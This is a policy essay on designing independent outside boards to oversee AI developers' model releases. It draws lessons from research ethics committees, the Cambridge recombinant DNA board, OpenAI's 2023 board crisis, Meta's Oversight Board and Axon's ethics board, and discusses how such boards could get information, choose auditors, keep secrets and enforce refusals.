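American research ethics committees, known as institutional review boards, are an example of expert boards that include an outsider. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires each committee to have "at least one member who is not otherwise affiliated with the institution" or closely related to someone who is. The committee can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and the institution's officials can't overrule a refusal. Approval takes a majority of the members present, so a lone outside member can't block a study that most of the others support.

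For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues observed and recorded 17 meetings at large medical research centres and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Community members were seldom the primary reviewer, who leads the discussion of a study, and were hesitant about taking that role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members. They contributed much more to discussions of studies they hadn't been assigned to review, where they concentrated on the information patients received in the consent form. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a nonscientific view more than they represented the community.

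Some of this reflects how committees work and has little to do with outsiders. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012), a study of meetings at eight leading academic medical centres, found that chairs and primary reviewers contributed a great deal and everyone else little. A community member who is never a primary reviewer therefore misses the role in which members other than the chair say most. An AI board could make an outsider the primary reviewer for every important release and give that person technical help.

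Outside members need confidence as well as knowledge. Klitzman's *Institutional Review Board Community Members* cites a survey of 32 nonaffiliated and nonscientific members on 11 committees. They had served for more than eight years on average and 72% had advanced degrees, yet 88% had at times felt intimidated or disrespected by the scientists, and 78% wanted more education. By contrast, *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that nonscientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) said others on the committee listened to them. Both results are self-reported, but they suggest that a committee's habits can considerably affect outside members' confidence.

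Community members seem to change decisions on matters they understand. Klitzman interviewed 46 people, mostly committee chairs and administrators. One chair said that the committee gave extra weight to community members' opinions and would put a study on hold if its consent form wasn't clear. Doctors know the vocabulary too well to read a consent form as a patient would. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* reports a survey of 28 nonscientists, 89% of whom responded. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents considered reviewing consent forms their main duty.

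Lay members of research ethics boards can help make consent forms clearer, but a clear form can still describe a badly designed experiment. Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, reviewed 38 studies from around the world and found that lay members rely heavily on scientists to assess the rest of the research plan. Outsiders on an AI board might similarly improve the public safety summary but leave the test results to the engineers.

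One study in the review found that nonscientists on ethics committees saw themselves as people without expertise, while members of community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their own communities. Giving outside members a defined subject, such as how a model might affect schools or small hospitals, could therefore help them speak up.

More seats for outside members might help too. Two American advisory bodies have recommended that public members make up at least a quarter of each committee, according to the National Academies. But Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence about which mix of members makes a committee most effective, so it is hard to say how many outsiders would be enough.

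### Nine citizens and recombinant DNA

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Some residents and scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared that a dangerous microbe might escape. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and decided to create an Experimentation Review Board.

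The city manager considered a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but rejected the idea because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He instead appointed nine lay residents and gave them two months, according to The Harvard Crimson. His concern also applies to an AI board with two equal sides and one neutral member, whom everyone could end up lobbying.

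The board members needed more time, so the council extended the moratorium by another three months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts. After hearing from scientists on both sides, the board reported in January 1977 and recommended allowing the research under national guidelines with extra restrictions. The city's rules went beyond the national ones by requiring safety training for laboratory workers and seats for technicians' representatives on the committees that oversaw the work.

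The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two biologists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board. Wald said it had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself". Their praise is good evidence that lay people can learn enough to handle a technical dispute fairly. It is weaker evidence that the board reached the right answer, although the research has since proved much safer than many people feared.

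The board had advantages that an AI board might lack. The riskier experiments couldn't start while it was studying them, so it could ask more questions without missing the decision. It also had to settle only one general question, whereas a release board would face a new model every few months. Well-informed critics such as Wald could speak freely even though they worked at Harvard. At a frontier developer, most of the people who know an unreleased model well have signed confidentiality agreements.

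Citizens might therefore be more useful in setting general conditions than in judging each model. They could spend several months deciding how much risk to accept and which tests a model must pass, and leave specialists to check whether each model passes.

### What OpenAI's directors were told

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Helen Toner, one of its directors at the time, said on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of the launch and learned about it on Twitter. Three of the directors were OpenAI executives, so she presumably meant the others. She also said that Sam Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so it was almost impossible for the board to know how well those processes worked.

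Toner voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so she isn't a neutral witness. Management may also have had an innocent reason for not telling the board about ChatGPT, since OpenAI regarded it as a modest research preview and developers could already use similar models. But that would mean management misjudged the most important launch in the company's history as too minor to mention. A rule that requires notice of "significant" releases would allow the same mistake unless it defined significance in advance.

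OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint safety board that was meant to approve major releases. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, describes a meeting at which Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the model's release and without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors learned of this when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, told the New York Times about the test in 2024. Microsoft first denied the account, then confirmed that it had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

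Toner's interview and Kokotajlo's statement are first-hand accounts, while the story of the three approvals is a journalist's reconstruction. Together they suggest that the directors' formal power was of little use when they didn't know there was a decision to make. In Hagey's account, the directors learned more from one request for paperwork and one hallway conversation than from the official briefings.

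### METR and the evidence that Anthropic redacted

In a more recent case, outsiders had far better access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal Anthropic data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

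METR also concluded that Anthropic's risk report from August had understated this acceleration. A director or trustee who had read only the August report would have underestimated how quickly the company was approaching more dangerous capabilities. The mistake was not necessarily deliberate, since research progress is difficult to measure and the pace may have changed after August. An independent check found it within about three months, while a board that relied on management might have found it much later or not at all.

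Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. This is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. The redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. A mandated board could do better than the public if its members could read the unredacted version and someone other than the company decided what to remove from the published one.

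### Documents, staff and direct contact

A right to see documents is the simplest remedy, but it matters who holds it. In Germany, a supervisory board may inspect the company's books and hire experts for particular tasks. The right belongs to the board as a whole, so where shareholder and employee representatives have equal seats, the shareholders' side can block an inspection with the chair's casting vote. A single member can demand a report, but management writes it. An AI law could let any two outside members request documents without a majority vote.

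Outside members should be able to see the original test results, including those from failed or abandoned tests, as well as written objections from staff. An accurate summary can still leave out the result that mattered. Outside members also need these documents before the company sets a launch date, when a bad result is easiest to act on.

Few part-time members could read thousands of pages of test results, so they would need staff. Schuett and colleagues suggest that directors find an independent ally inside the company, such as its internal auditors. Allies on the company's payroll may still worry about their careers. A small team that the outside members hired and paid from a protected budget would be safer, and it could run its own tests. But Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect a board to do it for them.

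Germany has a useful rule on paying for expertise. Works councils, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace, usually have to show that they need an outside expert before the employer must pay for one. Since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council's job requires it to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer must still agree on the expert, the scope of the work and the cost, and a labour court can settle disputes. This process could take longer than an AI release allows, so a release board would need to choose its experts and have the money ready beforehand.

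The works council rule covers AI used at work, such as software that sorts job applications, and it doesn't let the expert or the council stop a developer from releasing a model. But it presumes that lay representatives need expert help, so they don't have to prove it. An AI law could make the same presumption for outside board members.

Outside members could also interview employees without a manager in the room, for example by asking each person who tested a model what the briefing left out. Executives may respond by telling fewer employees about awkward results, much as the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model tells the board less. That would hurt the company, since its engineers need the same results to do their jobs.

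Employees also need protection when they raise a problem themselves. Schuett and colleagues describe an engineer who finds a serious flaw while the research lead threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. They suggest an ethics board could be a trusted contact, because an employee can tell it secrets that would be dangerous to publish. At least one member would need experience with whistleblowers, since a clumsy response could expose the person who came forward.

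California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. A model could go from testing to release within a quarter. The duty also covers only the company's own officers and directors, so an outside committee might hear nothing. A law could require the company to send urgent reports to every outside member within a day.

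Even good access to released models would not cover the models that companies use internally. Stix and colleagues point out that outsiders know very little about these models. They recommend that companies write a safety document before internal use begins and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Companies could also share it with outside board members.

### Who chooses the auditor?

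Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have made a voluntary commitment to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against.

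An auditor can supply the independent test in the worked example, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* finds this conflict of interest in several American plans to license private verifiers to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire these verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court.

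AI Frontiers proposes requiring liability insurance instead. Insurers lose their own money if they underestimate a risk, so someone outside the company has a strong reason to look closely. This works less well for the worst disasters, because a catastrophe could cost far more than an insurer has to lose.

The design of an audit matters at least as much as the auditor's good intentions. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. Every system gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which outsiders who examine AI products have struggled to get. The paper also stresses independent selection and pay for auditors, clear standards, and publication of the results.

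Two examples show what goes wrong without these safeguards. HireVue, a hiring-software company, controlled the publication of an audit it had paid for, which led to conflicting reports about the findings. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised that its software was completely accurate according to a method it attributed to a civil liberties group. That claim did not address the legal objections to how the company had collected people's photographs.

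Outside board members could solve part of this problem by choosing the auditor, setting the questions and receiving the full report at the same time as management. The company would still pay the auditor, but the fee would be fixed so that the company couldn't reduce it after a bad result. The members should also ask what share of dangerous models the auditor's tests would miss. Without that figure, they can't tell whether a clean report leaves a 1% or a 6% chance that the model is dangerous.

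### Secrets and leaks

Every extra person who sees a secret can leak it, by accident or on purpose. Suppose each outside member has a 1% chance of leaking something serious in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 6% with six members and about 11% with twelve. Their staff and auditors would add to the risk. A spy service might also find a part-time member's home computer easier to break into than a developer's network.

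The damage from a leak depends on what gets out. A leaked launch date might cost the company some money. Instructions for getting around a model's safeguards could help criminals, and details of a new training method could help a careless competitor catch up. Developers therefore have good reasons to limit outside members' access, but they can also use those reasons to hide a bad result.

Outside members rarely need the most dangerous material. To judge whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they need to know how the testers worked, how often the model succeeded and whether specialists found its answers useful, but not the answers themselves, and almost never the model's weights. The company could let members read sensitive results in a secure room. Two or three members with security clearance could check the material the others don't see and tell them whether the summary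 of it was fair.

Giving clearance to only some outside members lowers the risk of leaks but leaves them knowing slightly more than the others. If management chose who got clearance, it could give its favourites the best information, so the outside members should make that choice themselves and rotate the role, subject to ordinary security checks.

Secrecy is especially awkward for representative members. If a delegate from a union or citizens' group can't describe a model to the people who chose them, the delegate can't ask what those people think of it, and the group can't easily judge whether the delegate voted well. A board could publish each vote with a short explanation immediately, then release more detail once the danger has passed. It could also consult the public in advance on general questions, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for a useful medical model, without revealing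 that such a model already exists.

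## Do companies comply when an outside board says no?

Even well-informed outside members have little power if the company can remove them or ignore their decisions. No outside board has publicly blocked a frontier model against the developer's wishes, so the evidence on compliance comes from other kinds of refusals. Meta's Oversight Board has the longest public record of these.

### A board that Meta pays for

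Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' personal data and hate speech on Facebook had contributed to violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, judging whether each decision followed Meta's own rules and whether those rules respect international human rights law.

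The trust that funds the Board is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back money it has committed when it dislikes a ruling. In 2024 the company promised at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 the Board announced that Meta had added enough to keep it running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Nobody else pays into the trust, so as 2028 approaches, members will be judging the company they depend on for funding in 2029.

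Meta chose many of the first members of its Oversight Board, as one of them recounts in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, but the Board now recruits its own. It had 20 members in July 2026, including the constitutional lawyer Kenji Yoshino. In the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), he said that during a long series of interviews before joining, he kept asking whether the Board's rulings would really bind Meta, because he didn't want to be a "heat shield" for the company.

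### Rulings on single posts

The Oversight Board's rulings bind Meta under the Board's charter, unless obeying one would break the law. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of ruling: full reviews, rapid reviews of urgent cases, and short rulings on posts where Meta reversed its decision after the Board picked the case. The Board has issued more than 200 rulings, and Yoshino says Meta has obeyed every order to restore or remove a post.

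Most of these orders required very little sacrifice from Meta. Yoshino thinks many of them corrected obvious mistakes that nobody at Meta had looked at properly. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation from inside the company, agrees that Meta is often happy to reverse such errors.

A Cambodian case was a harder test. In 2023 Hun Sen, then the prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence in a Facebook video, and Meta left it up. The Board ordered Meta to remove it. Yoshino recalls that members waited nervously, because Hun Sen could have shut down the country's internet or expelled Facebook. Meta removed the video anyway. The Board also advised Meta to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months, but that advice wasn't binding, and Meta declined to follow it.

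### 75% or 80% of the recommendations?

The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies, and Meta must answer publicly within 60 days. By the end of 2025 Meta had answered 326 recommendations, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The two sides count what happened next differently:

| Who is counting | Share | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 80% of 326 | Recommendations it has committed to carry out, or to explore carrying out |
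| Oversight Board | 75% of more than 300 | Recommendations that Meta has carried out in whole or in part |

Meta's figure, from its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), is close to the 81% of 309 in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*. It is a looser measure, because a company can explore an idea for years and then drop it. The Oversight Board tracks the results itself and asks Meta for proof, according to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

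Meta and the Board can also disagree about whether a recommendation has been carried out. The Board wanted researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a post-tracking tool that Meta has closed, to get quick access to its replacement. It would consider this done when Meta shared a list of the former users and showed that at least 75% of them had got access within three weeks. In an appendix to its half-yearly report, Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, and marked the recommendation complete. The appendix covers 89 items, of which Meta marked 21 complete, 49 in progress and 17 long-term. It planned no further updates on the other two.

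Neither percentage weights recommendations by importance. Some recommendations have clearly led to changes. After the Board criticised a programme that gave famous users' posts extra review before removal, Meta cut the time it took to settle most of those reviews by 96%. But Meta has not published the data the Board requested on how accurately it enforces its rules against threats.

Yoshino now believes the recommendations have achieved more than the binding rulings, because they deal with the causes of mistakes. This is good evidence that outside advice can be useful, but weaker evidence that outsiders can restrain a company, since Meta chooses which advice to take. Klonick has heard from senior people at Meta who opposed the Board and later came to like it. She attributes this partly to the difficult thinking the Board does for Meta's policy team.

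### Meta changes its rules

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and allow more kinds of speech. Meta dropped its ban on calling gay people mentally ill and stopped scanning for "less severe policy violations", according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

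Meta doesn't appear to have asked for the Board's advice before announcing the changes, and it didn't have to. In April the Board complained that Meta had announced them hastily and departed from its usual procedure. The Board made 17 recommendations, all of which Meta was free to reject. By November, Meta had already replaced fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which are corrections written by users. That month it asked for the Board's opinion, but only on extending Community Notes to other countries.

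Meta did this without disobeying any ruling. It changed the rules that the Board applies, which affected far more posts than 200 rulings could. The Board can still use human rights law to find fault with a new rule when it judges a particular post, but it can't restore the old one.

AI developers can do the same. According to Just Security, when Anthropic replaced its safety policy in February 2026, it almost entirely removed its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. An outside board that could only check whether Anthropic followed its policy would then have had much less to enforce.

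### What Board members want from AI companies

In 2026 several Board members urged AI companies to copy parts of the model. In July, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) called for independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and could be removed only for cause. The company couldn't withdraw the body's funding, and it would have to obey some decisions and respond publicly to the rest. The body would judge the company by standards that management couldn't change when they became inconvenient.

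By these tests, Yoshino and Lemos find Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust innovative but far too secretive, and they object to its trustees' one-year terms. They think legislation is necessary too, but too slow to rely on alone.

In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) drew on her time on the Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would need. The title alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. A company under a binding board similarly has to accept limits before it knows which launch it will most want to make.

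On 1 October the Oversight Board addressed an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), to the people building AI. Days earlier, six companies, including Meta, had signed a document with President Trump that promised independent committees to oversee AI safety. According to Report.az's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026), these committees could sit "within or alongside" the companies' own boards of directors. A committee made up of a company's own directors would not meet Yoshino and Lemos's conditions.

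None of these proposals would give outsiders half the seats on a company's board of directors. The Oversight Board has no seats on Meta's board and consists entirely of outsiders, so its members have no managers to outvote. In exchange, its remit is very narrow. This alternative to equal representation is probably easier for a company to accept.

The members have an interest in promoting boards of this kind, since more of them would bring the members influence and perhaps paid work. The Board wants to extend its work to other companies, and in July it published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study that tested ten AI models. No AI company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board by then, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The members don't hide their connection to the Board, though, and are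 frank about its failures.

One failure is that no other social media company joined Meta's Oversight Board. Several told Yoshino that they saw the Board as belonging to Meta and could read its published opinions for free. Others told Klonick that their reputations weren't suffering enough for them to need a board. Yoshino expects AI companies to hold back too, until a disaster forces them to act.

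### Is a model like a post?

Kevin Frazier, the podcast's other host, doubts that the comparison holds. He thinks it is easy to decide whether a post urging transgender people to kill themselves should stay up, but much harder to decide whether a company should develop an AI agent that could replace 10,000 workers in three days, a question few people have the knowledge, time and resources to judge. Klonick adds that the Oversight Board protects the rights of individual users, whereas a body like Anthropic's trust is meant to deal with the safety of humanity as a whole.

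Timing is another difference. The Oversight Board usually acts after Meta has made its decision. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but an AI company can't undo a cyberattack its model has already helped someone carry out. The founding member who wrote for Just Security accepts this point and wants an AI board to anticipate dangers, because reviewing cases only after the harm would be too slow.

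A board overseeing an AI developer would also have less law to apply. Human rights law gives Meta's Oversight Board detailed principles on free speech that Meta didn't write. It gives much less guidance on how well a model may score on a test of biological weapons knowledge before a company must withhold the model.

An AI board would have one advantage over Meta's Oversight Board, which can hear only a tiny share of the disputes over billions of posts. A developer releases a handful of major models a year, so an AI board could examine every one.

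Yoshino argues in reply to critics that the three principles he shares with Lemos (independent members, outside standards and openness) are about how to control a powerful company, whatever it makes. His argument is convincing for funding, terms of office and published reasons, but it doesn't show that an AI company would obey a board. Meta has accepted rulings that affected a single post, whereas delaying a model could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars.

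### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six directors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive without asking staff or investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had already argued with him over what he told them.

Nobody had the authority to overrule the vote, so staff and investors pressured the directors instead. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them stood to lose a great deal of money, because the crisis put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some investors considered suing the directors but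 had weak grounds, because the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission.

Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board, as Stokel-Walker notes, and only Adam D'Angelo stayed.

The board used its formal power to fire Altman, and he got his job back only after the directors agreed. But the board could not run the company without him. To do that, it needed engineers who would stay, a partner that would keep supplying money and computing power, and a successor the staff would accept. It had secured none of these before it voted. It also explained so little in public that employees had hardly any reason to side with it.

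An outside law firm later found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but had not conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. The episode therefore shows how hard it can be to make a refusal last, but not how staff would react to a well-explained decision about a dangerous model.

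A board's decision to block a release would probably be easier to sustain than a decision to fire the chief executive. The chief executive and employees keep their jobs, and staff are unlikely to resign in large numbers over a two-month delay. But if a board blocked one profitable model after another, employees with shares might start to see the board as the problem, and a rival could offer to hire them.

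Klonick wonders what makes Anthropic's trust any better protected than an ordinary board. One difference is that the trustees aren't directors, so they could still replace the directors if the directors gave in to pressure. But the trustees would have as much trouble as an ordinary board replacing several thousand employees.

### Axon's armed drones

In 2018 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board that could only advise. In spring 2022 its members voted 8–4 against even a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Shortly afterwards, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader plan than the one the board had rejected.

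Board members had pleaded with Axon not to make the announcement, and nine of the twelve resigned over it. Within days, the resignations and heavy public criticism led Smith to pause the project, which the 8–4 vote had failed to do. However, members can resign only once, and Axon was then free to design what came next.

Axon replaced the board with another advisory group, which also had no veto. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones for police and military teams. It doesn't appear to have sold an armed drone since, so the pause has lasted, at least in that narrow sense.

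In 2019 Axon's ethics board advised against putting face recognition in body cameras, and the company agreed. In December 2025 Axon began testing the technology on cameras worn by police in Edmonton, Canada. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, told the Associated Press that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert scrutiny. The technology may well have improved since 2019, but the board no longer existed to judge whether it had improved enough.

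### How a company can get round a refusal

These cases, and some from earlier in OpenAI's history, suggest six ways a company can avoid complying when a board says no. The last column of the table assumes a law that creates the board and specifies who may sue.

| Way out | Example | Safeguard | Who could go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the refusal | Axon and its board's 8–4 vote | No release without recorded approval | Outside members or the attorney general |
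| Change the rules | Meta in January 2025 | The board must consent to weaker rules | Outside members |
| Replace the members | OpenAI after Altman's return | Fixed terms, with removal only for cause | The removed member |
| Cut the funds | A threat to any board that one company pays for | A fixed levy set by law | The board as a body |
| Move the decision elsewhere | Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India | Rules that cover partners, subsidiaries and internal use | The attorney general |
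| Let staff and investors resist | OpenAI in November 2023 | The same rules for every developer | Nobody |

The ban on removing members without cause would not have protected OpenAI's directors, because they resigned. A law could let the groups that chose the outside members, or a court, replace any who resign, so that management would gain nothing by pressuring them to leave. It could also keep a refusal in force until the new members had studied the evidence and voted to lift it.

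A rule that the board must consent to weaker standards could also keep a bad test in place for years. Developers sometimes need to change a test because it no longer measures anything useful, and a stubborn board could refuse. Letting changes take effect after a public notice period, unless the outside members object and give reasons, would take care of routine updates.

Staff leaving for another company is the hardest way around a board to prevent, since a judge can't make engineers stay. Requiring the same approval from every developer would help. OpenAI's employees could threaten to move to Microsoft partly because no outside board there could have blocked their work. If Microsoft had needed similar consent before releasing a similar model, moving would have saved their chief executive's job but would not have let them release a model the board had blocked. Investors would also have had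 less to gain from the move.

### Who could enforce the decision?

If Meta ignored a ruling by its Oversight Board, the user who had won would probably have little chance in court, because the rulings are binding under a charter, not a law. The main sanction would be embarrassment. That may be enough to make a company comply if it set up a board to repair its reputation, but a developer in a hurry to release a model might accept brief bad publicity.

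The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a role at OpenAI because of its nonprofit. According to Fortune, former employees warned in 2025 that the company's first restructuring plan would weaken the two officials' power to protect the public, OpenAI's beneficiaries. The later settlements kept both officials involved. Neither stepped in to block Altman's return in 2023, and it isn't clear what they could have objected to once the directors had agreed to the deal.

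An attorney general has lawyers and the authority to demand documents, but also has other priorities and sometimes faces an election. The board's outside members know sooner when a company has bypassed them. A law could let any two of them sue, so that members on the company's side couldn't block the case by voting against it. It could also make the company pay the reasonable legal costs of the members who sue. Letting anyone affected by AI sue would mean more people watching for violations, but it would also let competitors delay a rival's launch.

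Fines are a poor way to enforce a refusal. If a company would earn $300 million by launching a model against the board's wishes and had a 50% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $600 million to make the launch unprofitable on average. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

A court order to stop the launch would do more, provided the judge only had to decide whether the release needed the board's approval and whether the board gave it. Those facts are easy to check, but judges are badly placed to decide whether a model is too dangerous, and the two sides' experts could argue about it for months. The law should therefore let the court enforce the vote without deciding whether the board was right, and leave the company a separate appeal if it thinks the board acted in bad faith.

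It also matters which side has to sue. If releases need the board's approval, the company has to challenge a refusal in court, and the model stays unreleased while the case continues. If releases go ahead unless the board objects, and the company ignores an objection, the outside members have to get a court order before the launch, perhaps within hours. If anyone can download the model's weights, an order that came a day late would be useless because people would already have copies.
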